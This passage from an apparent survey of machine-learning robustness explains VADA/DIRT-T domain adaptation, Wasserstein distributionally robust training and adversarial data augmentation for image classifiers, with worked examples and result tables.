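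Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built two methods on the cluster assumption: inputs form clusters, and inputs in the same cluster have the same label. If so, a good decision boundary runs through the sparse regions between clusters. Their first method, VADA, combines the ordinary loss on the source with four other terms:

- the VAT penalty on source images;
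- the VAT penalty on target images;
- the entropy of the model's predictions on target images, which is low when the model is confident;
- a domain-adversarial term, which trains the network's features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from. (This is "adversarial" in another sense, and doesn't perturb any inputs.)

Minimising entropy alone can leave the decision boundary in the middle of a cluster, because a flexible network can be confident at every target image in its training set and still switch labels a tiny distance away. VAT penalises those switches.

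The second method, DIRT-T, starts from a trained VADA model and drops the source data. Shu and colleagues reasoned that the best classifier for both domains together may not be the best for the target. DIRT-T keeps lowering the VAT penalty and the entropy on target images, and also penalises KL divergence from the previous version of the model so that the boundary moves gradually. Without the KL penalty, accuracy fell at once when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two sets of object photographs whose clusters are much less distinct than those of handwritten digits.

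The table shows target accuracy with and without VAT. MNIST-M contains MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

| Source → target | Source only | VADA without VAT | VADA | VADA, then DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
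| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 86.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 78.3% | – |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The gains over source-only training are large, but most of them don't come from VAT. Adding VAT to the other terms raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average. VAT accounts for nearly all of VADA's gain from SVHN to MNIST, about a fifth of the gain from MNIST to SVHN, and none from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, where adding it lowered accuracy slightly. That row has no DIRT-T entry because STL-10 has too few training images to estimate the entropy well, which made DIRT-T unreliable.

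Preprocessing mattered more than VAT on the hardest task. All the figures in the table come from images with standardised brightness and contrast in each colour channel. Without this step, VADA's accuracy from MNIST to SVHN fell from 73.3% to 47.5%, though on some easier tasks the step made VADA slightly worse. Shu and colleagues also chose the settings for each task using 1,000 labelled target images, which a developer with an unlabelled target wouldn't have.

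VADA also helped outside vision. On recognising people's movements from Wi-Fi signals, with training in one room and testing in another, it raised accuracy from 35.7% to 53.0%, and DIRT-T did not improve it further.

### Independent tests and successors

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, retested VADA and many other methods under common conditions, again using target labels to choose the best settings. Office-31 has photographs of office objects from Amazon, webcams and digital cameras. OfficeHome has everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, so its changes of style are closer to those in PACS.

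| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office-31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| Entropy minimisation | 56.4% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| VADA | 93.0% | 85.5% | 62.2% |

VADA contains the other two methods and adds VAT, yet domain-adversarial training alone did better on all three benchmarks. On OfficeHome, VADA did no better on average than training on the source only. It gained between 1.8 and 6.7 points on the three tasks with clip art as the target, where domain-adversarial training gained more, and lost accuracy on eight of the other nine. The search may have put VADA at a disadvantage, because every method got the same number of random trials and VADA has more settings to tune. Even so, these results are fairly strong evidence that the success on digits and traffic signs does not carry over to varied pictures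 of objects.

Musgrave and colleagues found that choosing a model without target labels was a bigger problem. On MNIST → MNIST-M, the best label-free rule they tried picked a model with 67.0% accuracy when one with about 95% was available. That loss of about 28 points is far larger than any gain or loss from VAT.

Most later methods combine VAT with other techniques. *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) smooths the model's output along the lines between pairs of images, which extend much further than a small ball around each image. When both methods were followed by DIRT-T, it reached 95.1% from MNIST to SVHN, compared with 76.5% for VADA. *Model Adaptation* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) is designed for cases where privacy rules or file sizes make the source data unavailable. It applies the VAT penalty and entropy minimisation to target images alone, and adds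 artificial target-style images from a generator. *A3* (2024) also adapts without source data, and combines a VAT loss with a domain-adversarial one.

*CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) applies VAT to time series. It matches source and target features class by class, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the target, and adds VAT to keep those labels stable. On activity recognition from smart-device sensors, the method reached 81.82% accuracy with a convolutional network, compared with 80.11% for DIRT-T. DIRT-T also uses VAT, so this comparison mainly tests the class-by-class matching. Across all nine combinations of three datasets and three network types, CPDA had the highest accuracy in five.

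### When smoothness fails

On its own, VAT assumes only that a perturbation of length ε doesn't change the correct label. Adapting to a new domain also requires that the target inputs of each class lie close enough together for correct predictions to spread between them, and that enough of the model's first predictions are right.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) makes this precise by assuming "expansion", which means that the set of inputs close to any sufficiently small part of a class is larger than that part by some constant factor. A pocket of misclassified inputs inside a mostly correct class then always has correctly classified neighbours, and training for consistency can shrink the pocket from its edges. In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to cases where the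 classes stay the same but their make-up changes, such as when the source and target contain different breeds of dog. They proved that, under the expansion assumption, labels can spread from a classifier trained on the source to the target.

It's unclear how well real images fit this account. Two photographs of different dogs are usually much further apart in pixels than any sensible ε, so the balls around training images rarely touch. Any spreading probably happens through features that the images share inside the network. That may be why the methods do well on digits, where images of a class look alike, but unevenly on OfficeHome.

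A spurious feature breaks the second requirement. A model that learned to recognise cows by green pasture might give pictures of cows on sand a 70% probability of "camel". VAT trains the model to keep that 70% throughout the neighbourhood of each picture, and entropy minimisation pushes it towards 100%. The cows on sand may form a cluster with no decision boundary running through it, so both losses are low even though every prediction is wrong.

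Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, saw a related failure when trying to protect adapted models against attack. They perturbed target images within an ℓ∞ ball, using the model's own predictions as labels, and trained the model to give the same answer for the clean and perturbed versions. They abbreviate this method as VAT, for "vanilla adversarial training", but it is different from virtual adversarial training. In tests with five adaptation methods, accuracy on clean target images fell considerably, while accuracy under attack rose only a little. They argue that, without labels to correct it, training for agreement can change a correct prediction for a clean image to match the wrong prediction for its perturbed copy, and that such errors then accumulate. They largely avoided this by finishing the adaptation first, freezing that model, and using its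 predictions to train a second, robust model.

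## From perturbed inputs to shifted distributions: Sinha et al. (2018)

VADA and DIRT-T need images from the target domain. A developer who has none can instead define a set of distributions that might include the target, and train the model to do well on the worst of them. This approach, called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), solves

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)]

where Q ranges over every distribution within a set distance of the source, and E_Q is the average over Q.

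DRO dates from the 1950s, but before 2017 its algorithms mostly handled simple models. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017, presented at ICLR 2018) extended DRO to neural networks. Namkoong and Duchi also co-wrote Volpi's paper on unseen domains, which builds on this theory.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average cost of moving the mass of one to form the other. For example, suppose each image is a single pixel. In the source, half the images have brightness 0.2 and half 0.6, while in the target half have 0.3 and half 0.9. If the cost is the squared distance moved, moving 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 costs ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.05, while moving 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3 costs 0.29. No way of moving the mass costs less than 0.05, so that is the distance.

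The KL divergence of this target from this source is infinite, because the source gives zero probability to 0.3 and 0.9. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that such divergences are poor measures of shifts to entirely new inputs. A KL ball around a training set contains only distributions that reweight the training images, while a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over images outside the training set.

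Sinha and colleagues make the cost of changing a label infinite, so only the inputs can change under Q. This limits Q to covariate shifts.

### Hard balls and average budgets

The p-Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of the distance moved, then takes the p-th root. In the brightness example the 2-Wasserstein distance is √0.05, or 0.224. Larger values of p give more weight to the longest moves, and at p = ∞ the distance is the length of the longest move.

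A distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the source is therefore one that can be made by moving each image by at most ε. The worst such distribution puts every image at the highest-loss point of its own norm ball. This gives exactly the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, so PGD training was already a form of DRO. Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved this equivalence in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes a version of it.

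With p = 2, the limit applies to the average squared movement, so some images can move far if others move little. This limit still allows every shift that the hard ball permits, so the worst-case loss is at least as high. Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST networks with p = 2, 3, 4 and 7 and recorded how far each training image moved. As p grew, the distances clustered around the overall limit of 0.1, as the theory predicts.

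An attack can do much more damage when its limit applies on average rather than to each image. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255. Accuracy was 57.05% when the limit applied to each image and 42.99% when it applied to the root-mean-square movement across images. Fine-tuning against the average-limit attack raised these figures to 59.99% and 50.53%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. For three networks that had already trained on extra data, fine-tuning raised accuracy by one to five points under the average limit but lowered it by one to three under the per-image limit.

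### One perturbation per input

A direct search over all distributions near the source is not feasible for a neural network. But the only thing that links one image's movement to another's is the shared budget. If a price γ per unit of cost replaces the budget, the training program can choose each perturbation separately. For one image this gives the robust surrogate loss

φ(x, y) = max over δ of [L(θ, x + δ, y) − γc(δ)]

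where c(δ) is the cost of the move. For continuous losses and costs, a duality theorem connects it to the original problem:

max over Q within the budget of E_Q[L] = min over γ ≥ 0 of (γ × budget + E[φ])

The left side can't exceed the right. By the definition of φ, an image that moves by δ has a loss of at most φ(x, y) + γc(δ). The average loss over all images is therefore at most E[φ] plus γ times the average cost, and the average cost is within the budget. The harder part of the proof shows that the best γ makes the two sides equal.

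Sinha and colleagues choose γ in advance, and accept whatever budget results. Their training loop is:

1. Draw a training image.
2. Starting from the clean image, take several gradient steps (15 in their experiments) that raise L(θ, x + δ, y) − γc(δ).
3. Update the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed image.

There is no projection step, because the penalty keeps the image from moving too far. Training takes 5–10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other multi-step adversarial training.

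Suppose two images have losses that are linear in the input, with gradient norms 1 and 3. Let the transport cost be ½‖δ‖² and γ = 10. Moving the first image a distance t along its gradient raises its loss by t and incurs a penalty of 5t², so the best distance is 0.1. For the second image it is 0.3. The losses rise by 0.1 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.50. The mean squared movement is 0.05, as in the brightness example, so the matching hard ball has a radius of 0.224. Moving both images that far raises their losses by 0.224 and 0.671, for a mean of only 0.447.

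The duality theorem gives the same answer. With γ = 10 and the budget equal to the average cost of 0.025, γ × budget is 0.25. The surrogate losses exceed the clean losses by 0.05 and 0.45, a mean of 0.25, so the total is 0.50. With γ = 5 or γ = 20, the total for the same budget would be 0.625, so 10 is the right value of γ for this budget.

For linear losses, the average budget raises the mean loss by the radius times the root-mean-square gradient norm (2.236 here), while the hard ball raises it by the radius times the mean gradient norm (2 here). The two increases are equal when all the gradients have the same norm, and differ most when a few images are much more sensitive than the rest. Bai and colleagues apply the root-mean-square formula to neural networks as an approximation that is accurate only for small budgets.

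In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) proved that, for linear regression with squared error and a budget of any size, the worst case is exactly adversarial training with a separate radius for each example, subject to an overall limit. With prediction errors of 1 and 3, weights of length 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.224, the mean squared error rises from 5 to 5.94 under the hard ball and to 6.05 under the average budget. For p below 2, the worst-case error under the average budget is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the transport cost.

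A practical drawback of fixing γ is that the budget changes during training. If training halved both gradients in the two-image example, the moves would also halve and the mean squared movement would fall to a quarter, whereas the radius of a hard ball would stay the same. Bai and colleagues object that a chosen γ may be far from optimal for the budget the developer wants.

### Why a large γ makes the problem solvable

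PGD can stop at a local maximum that is not the worst point in the ball. A large enough γ prevents this if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input can't change abruptly. Suppose the gradient changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The loss then has an upward curvature of at most 4 in any direction. The cost ½‖δ‖² has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so subtracting γ times the cost with γ = 10 leaves a curvature of at most −6. The resulting objective is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly.

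Because the peak is unique, Danskin's theorem applies, so the gradient at the perturbed image is the true gradient of the surrogate loss. Sinha and colleagues proved that their training then converges at the same rate as ordinary training on smooth non-convex problems. It converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but the weights there may not be the best.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Their slope jumps at zero, and no γ is large enough to cancel that jump. Finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Sinha and colleagues instead used exponential linear units, which replace the corner with a smooth curve.

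Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, keep ReLU by adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging the loss over the noise, which makes any bounded loss smooth. For a loss between 0 and 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.25, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2/0.25² = 32 per unit of distance. Halving the standard deviation raises this limit to 128, and γ has to rise with it. The usual negative-log loss is unbounded, so the theorem needs a capped version. The guarantee applies to the classifier with noise added to its inputs.

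### The certificate

The theory also provides a certificate, a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

worst expected loss within the budget ≤ γ × budget + average φ on the training images + error term

for all weights, budgets and values of γ at once. This covers distributions near the true source, not just near the training images. The bound is tightest when the budget equals the average cost of the perturbations at that γ. In the two-image example it gives 0.50 at that budget, which is exact. At twice the budget it gives 0.75, where the true worst case is 0.71.

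The error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training images, but grows with the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge it can be prohibitively large for deep networks, and they leave it out of their plots. Without it, the certificate was almost tight near the budget reached in training on their synthetic data. A version of the certificate for a particular set of test images needs no error term, but covers only shifts of that set.

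Both versions require the true maximum in φ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed bound may be too low to be valid.

### Experiments on digits and a balancing pole

The MNIST experiment used γ ≈ 0.37 and the squared ℓ2 distance as the cost, without the factor of ½. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. ERM, the new method and three versions of hard-ball training all reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test digits. The new method had the lowest error under PGD attacks, although the hard-ball methods trained with the same root-mean-square movement.

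This advantage did not extend to large perturbations. When γ was halved, the inner problem lost strong concavity for more than 10% of the images, and the methods became harder to tell apart. Hard-ball methods trained under ℓ∞ did better against large attacks. Staib and Jegelka also ran the method of Sinha and colleagues on MNIST, and found that adversarial training with repeated FGSM steps did best. Their test attack was repeated FGSM, which probably favoured that form of training.

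In the experiment closest to OOD generalisation, a program learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. During robust training, Sinha and colleagues replaced each new state with a nearby, worse one, subject to a penalty, weighted by γ, for moving further from the original. They then doubled the pole's mass, halved its length or made gravity five times as strong. The table gives the average number of steps before failure over 1,000 trials of up to 400 steps each.

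| Test conditions | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains on conditions absent from training, with no loss of performance on the original task. But the program stored its estimates in a table of 30 angles by 15 angular speeds, so the result is little evidence about image networks. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random perturbations, which might have helped too.

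### Shifts outside the budget

The guarantee covers only targets close to the source. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) states this condition for its own OOD guarantee, which holds only within a given Wasserstein radius.

Even mild corruptions can be too far away for the certificate to be useful. Suppose a digit loses a little contrast, so that its black pixels rise to 0.1 and its white ones fall to 0.9. Each of the 784 pixels moves by 0.1, for a squared distance of 7.84. At the γ of the MNIST experiment, the γ × budget term alone is 2.9. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the certified upper bound is higher than the loss from guessing. A smaller γ would reduce this term, but it would also raise φ and make the inner problem harder to solve.

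Recent theory has relaxed the smoothness requirement more than the distance requirement. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the worst-case loss using only how much the loss can rise when an input moves a given distance, so the loss need not be smooth or even continuous. These bounds start from a ball around the training images, which must be large enough to contain the true source before they guarantee anything about new data. The required radius shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n) for N images with n values each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 values, that factor is 0.996, so the extra images barely reduce the radius. (Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so this is probably too pessimistic.)

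Robust training can help even when its guarantee is weak. The guarantee is an upper bound on the loss, and the model may do much better. In regression tests in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), robust training reduced prediction error on perturbed test data by up to about 10% compared with ERM. Such gains need to be tested directly, because they can't be inferred from the bound.

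Another reply is to use a different distance measure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or translation can move an image far in pixel distance while barely changing how it looks. Kumar and colleagues measure how much an image's colour balance, hue or brightness has changed. They randomly vary that property before classifying each image, and prove a bound on the accuracy loss that holds for any network. With Gaussian variation, accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points if the average shift is a quarter of the standard deviation, and by at most 38 if it equals the standard deviation.

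This measure allows large changes in pixels, but the developer has to know the kind of shift in advance. Changing the hue can't turn a photograph into a drawing, so the distance between them is infinite under this measure. Volpi and colleagues instead used distance between learned features, which doesn't require knowing the kind of shift.

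## Adversarial data augmentation for unseen domains: Volpi et al. (2018)

Volpi and colleagues presented adversarial data augmentation (ADA) at NeurIPS 2018. ADA uses the robust surrogate loss of Sinha and colleagues, but penalises perturbations by how much they change the network's features rather than the pixels. It also adds the perturbed images to the training set over K rounds, so the network trains on them repeatedly instead of once each. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still gives ADA as its first example of adversarial augmentation aimed at new domains.

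### Distance in the last hidden layer

A classifier's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers z, its features. The final layer holds one vector wⱼ for each class and gives class j the score wⱼ·z. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For changing x into x′, ADA charges

c(x, x′) = ½‖z − z′‖₂²

where z′ is the feature list of x′. Changing the label has an infinite cost, as before.

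Suppose the black background of a white digit turns red, and the background covers 820 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image. Then 820 red values rise from 0 to 1, so the squared pixel distance is 820. With γ = 1 and the same factor of ½, a pixel-based penalty would be 410, far more than the loss is likely to rise. If the features move by 0.1, ADA's penalty is 0.005. Volpi and colleagues call the feature space "semantic" because earlier research suggested that distances between the features of large networks tend to match differences in meaning.

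But a small penalty does not make such a change likely, because the loss depends on the image only through z. A recolouring that left z unchanged would also leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient would not point towards it. ADA can raise the loss only by moving z, generally towards the features of a wrong class, so large changes in colour or texture will appear only as a by-product.

A reviewer of Volpi et al. (2018) asked whether distance between features means much early in training, before the network has learned useful ones. The concern is reasonable because, in the digit experiments, the first perturbations come after 100 weight updates on batches of 32, when the network has seen less than a third of its 10,000 training images.

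Distance between features also has the scaling problem that Goodfellow and colleagues found in hidden layers. Doubling every feature and halving every class vector leaves the predictions unchanged but quadruples the penalty on every perturbation. The same γ can therefore restrict perturbations by different amounts in two networks, or in one network at two stages of training.

### The algorithm and its settings

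For digits, ADA works as follows:

1. Update the weights 100 times, each time on 32 images drawn at random from the current dataset. The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the dataset, as many as it had at the start.
3. Change each image by 15 gradient steps of size 1 that raise the loss minus γ times the feature cost of leaving the image drawn in step 2.
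4. Add the 10,000 changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been K rounds, then finish training on the enlarged dataset.

For street scenes, each round has 500 weight updates on batches of 8, and 50 gradient steps of size 2 on each image.

With K = 4, the final dataset has 50,000 images, four fifths of them perturbed. The search for perturbations takes little compute because it runs K times rather than at every weight update. Each round needs 150,000 single-image gradient computations, as many as 15-step PGD training uses in about 312 batches of 32 images. The drawback is that the stored images were hard for an earlier version of the network, and the algorithm does not check whether they remain hard during the long final stage.

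As in the method of Sinha and colleagues, a soft penalty limits movement, so an image can move any distance if the loss rises enough to outweigh the penalty. The steps have no fixed length, unlike those of FGSM and VAT, because each one is the gradient times the step size. An image that the network classifies confidently and correctly has a tiny gradient and will hardly move at first. For example, with two classes whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the gradient with respect to the features has length 0.71 when the correct class has a probability of 50%, and 0.0014 when it has a probability of 99.9%.

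Movement can also accumulate over the rounds. In Volpi and colleagues' formula for round k, the penalty is measured from the copy made in round k − 1, not from the original image. Four moves of length 1 in the same direction therefore incur a total penalty of 2γ, whereas a single move of length 4 would incur 8γ. Their printed algorithm differs slightly because it draws starting images from the whole enlarged dataset, so some are clean and others have already moved. A copy made in the fourth round has moved an average of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ (about 2.1) times, compared with exactly 4 under the formula. In both versions, the penalty for each move depends on the network's current features, so the total distance from the source has no fixed bound.

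The algorithm also departs from its justification in how it computes the gradient of the surrogate loss. Sinha and colleagues could use the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image because their cost doesn't depend on the weights. Volpi and colleagues use the same gradient, but their cost depends on the weights through the features. The gradient is still exact for the final layer's weights, which don't affect the cost, but for the other weights it treats the cost as fixed. Volpi and colleagues call the iterative procedure heuristic.

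### A Newton step in feature space

The theory describes one round of perturbation in two ways. Both assume that every possible feature vector z corresponds to some image, so the search can run over z instead of over pixels.

Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If the features shift by d, the loss minus the penalty is approximately

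L + v·d + ½dᵀHd − ½γ‖d‖₂²

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to d is zero, so v + Hd − γd = 0 and

d = (γI − H)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. Newton's method would jump straight to the point where the second-order approximation is flat, which is d = −H⁻¹v. That point could be a minimum, or very far away. Adding γI, known as Tikhonov regularisation, shortens the step and, if γ is larger than every eigenvalue of H, ensures that it leads uphill.

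Computing this step exactly would mean solving a large system of equations for every image. The gradient steps on the pixels approximate it with less computation. Volpi and colleagues prove that, for large γ, the features of the true worst-case image differ from those given by the Newton step by order 1/γ². The step itself is of order 1/γ, so the relative error shrinks as γ grows.

The starting assumption can't hold literally, because pixel values have a limited range and a continuous network maps them to a limited range of features. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU units, features also can't be negative. This matters little when γ is large, because then only features close to z are relevant. When γ is small, the ideal step may lead to features that no image has.

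### A penalty that depends on the data

The other description comes from dropping H. The best shift is then d = v/γ, which raises the loss by ‖v‖₂²/γ and incurs a penalty of half that. For the softmax loss, v is the average of the class vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities pⱼ, minus the vector w_y of the true class. The surrogate loss is therefore approximately

φ ≈ L + (1/2γ)‖w_y − Σ pⱼwⱼ‖₂²

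The extra term pulls the average class vector towards the true one, whereas ridge regularisation pulls all the weights towards zero whatever the data. The extra term is large when the model gives much of its probability to wrong classes with very different vectors, and close to zero when the model is confident and right.

Volpi and colleagues print 1/γ where this derivation gives 1/(2γ). For example, suppose the class vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the features are z = (2, 1), the true class is 1 and γ = 10. The scores are 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The average class vector is then (0.731, 0.269), and its squared distance from (1, 0) is 0.1447. The derived formula gives 0.1447/20 = 0.0072, while the printed formula gives 0.1447/10 = 0.0145.

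The exact maximum is at about z = (1.972, 1.028). The loss there is 0.01537 higher than the original loss and the penalty is 0.00784, so the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 0.0075. The printed theorem puts this excess between 0.0103 and 0.0241, so its lower bound is wrong. The proof in the appendix includes a factor of 2 that the theorem omits, and gives correct bounds of 0.0052 and 0.0121. The omission doubles the apparent strength of the regularisation but does not affect the algorithm, which never uses the formula.

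If the features were (6, 1) instead, the model would assign the true class a probability of 99.3%, and the extra term would be about 1,600 times smaller than at (2, 1). Like adversarial training of logistic regression, ADA therefore adds little to the loss for examples that already have large margins.

More seriously, the theorem may not apply to the experiments. It requires γ to exceed twice the length of the longest class vector multiplied by the sum of the lengths of all the class vectors. In the example this threshold is 4. Volpi and colleagues used γ = 1 in most of their experiments and don't report the lengths of their class vectors. With ten class vectors of equal length, γ = 1 would satisfy the condition only if each were shorter than 0.22.

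The condition is stricter than necessary, because no eigenvalue of H can exceed the squared length of the longest class vector. Under this bound, class vectors shorter than 1 would be enough for γ = 1. But Volpi and colleagues also tried values down to 10⁻⁶, for which the class vectors would have to be shorter than 0.001. To score one class five points above another, such a network would need a feature vector with a length of at least 2,500. The theory plausibly applies for large γ, but it is uncertain whether it applies at the default of 1, and it almost certainly does not apply at the smallest values.

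### Results on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits, resized to 32×32 and converted to colour format. They tested it on four other digit datasets: SVHN (house numbers), MNIST-M (digits on patches of photographs), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten postcodes). USPS is the closest to MNIST, and *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the other three as larger shifts.

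One reviewer objected that the paper had no results on MNIST itself, the source domain, where ADA might have reduced accuracy. Volpi and Murino (2019) supplied those results in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, where they retested ADA after training on all 50,000 MNIST images. The table gives accuracy from both papers. The ADA figures for 10,000 images are for γ = 1 and K = 4.

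| Test set | ERM, 10,000 images | ADA, 10,000 images | ERM, 50,000 images | ADA, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | – | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 81.9% |

With 10,000 images, ADA gained between 3.5 and 5.2 points on the three distant targets and lost 2.1 on USPS. These figures are averages over repeated runs (10 according to the text and the figure, 20 according to the caption of the detailed results). If the reported spreads are standard deviations, all four differences are more than twice their standard errors, so the gains and the loss are probably real.

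The gains were much smaller with 50,000 images. ADA gained 2.6 points on SVHN and 0.5 to 0.7 on the other targets, and only the SVHN gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The loss on USPS disappeared. ADA did not harm source accuracy, at least on this easy dataset.

ERM trained on five times as many ordinary digits did better on every target than ADA trained on 10,000 images. The two papers used different training settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of ADA's benefit came from acting as a regulariser when data were scarce. The extra MNIST digits helped even though they contain none of the colour, photographs or house numbers found in the targets.

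Volpi and Murino also tested robustness to changed appearance by inverting the test digits, so that white strokes on black became black strokes on white. ERM classified 43.6% of these correctly and ADA 44.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Inversion keeps the shape of the digit but changes nearly every pixel, which is the kind of shift that distance in feature space was meant to cover.

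Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss on USPS to its similarity to MNIST. They argue that the algorithm optimises for the worst case, so training doesn't explore the nearby region that contains USPS. The detailed results fit such a trade-off. Accuracy on USPS was below the baseline in all 44 combinations of 11 values of γ and four values of K, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. But optimising for the worst case over a set of distributions ought to protect every distribution in the set, including the near ones. If USPS was in the set, ADA failed to solve its worst-case problem there, and if USPS was outside the set, it wasn't near MNIST in feature space.

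Volpi and colleagues also compared ADA with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled target images. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. ADA did better on SYN, even though ADDA trained on many SYN images. ADDA's training did not converge on SVHN. ADA's results against ADDA may reflect ADDA's weaknesses more than ADA's strength, because VADA, which also uses target images, scored far higher than ADA on both MNIST-M and SVHN.

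### Why the penalty weight barely matters

The choice of γ made little difference, which is helpful because a developer with no target data has no sound way to choose it. The table shows accuracy with K = 4 for five of the 11 values that Volpi and colleagues tried.

| Test set | ERM | γ = 10⁻⁶ | γ = 10⁻³ | γ = 1 | γ = 10³ | γ = 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 32.8% | 34.3% | 33.5% | 30.4% | 34.0% |
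| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 78.1% |

Accuracy was lowest at γ = 10³ on all four targets but recovered at 10⁴, so it did not change steadily with γ. The number of rounds mattered more. Averaged over all 11 values of γ, accuracy on SVHN was 29.6% with one round, 31.3% with two, 32.0% with three and 33.1% with four.

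This insensitivity is convenient but hard to reconcile with the theory. At the exact maximum, the features have moved by ‖v‖₂/γ. With the class vectors of the earlier example, this distance is at most 0.00014 for γ = 10⁴, which is almost no movement, but could be as much as 1.4 million for γ = 10⁻⁶. If the images had reached these maxima, the two settings would have produced very different training sets.

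Something other than γ must have limited the movement, probably the number of steps when γ was small. After the features have moved by 10, the penalty's gradient is 10γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 10⁻³, while the loss gradient can be about 1. The penalty is then negligible, and the 15 steps limit how far the image moves. All values of γ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ would therefore give nearly the same images.

For very large γ, the step size may be the problem. Gradient ascent with steps of size 1 overshoots when γ times the squared sensitivity of the features to the pixels exceeds 2. At γ = 10⁴, this happens if the features change by more than about 0.014 per unit of change in the pixels. The first step moves the image away from its starting point, and the next moves it back past that point to a greater distance on the other side. A penalty meant to keep images close could therefore have moved them a long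 way. Measuring how far the images moved would settle this, but Volpi and colleagues don't report it.

Later researchers have criticised ADA for moving images too little. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) attributes this to the feature penalty, which it says severely limits the distance between an image and its perturbed copy. But if the penalty were the main obstacle, making it ten billion times weaker should have helped. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) says that adversarial examples often contain only localised perturbations. This criticism fits these results better, since a short run of small gradient steps would have that effect at any γ.

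Without a control using random perturbations of the same size, the experiments can't show how much of the gain depends on the perturbations being adversarial. ADA's extra rounds add copies and weight updates as well as distance, and the later copies come from a better-trained network. Goodfellow, Miyato and their colleagues had earlier found that random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones, but they used test data from the source domain.

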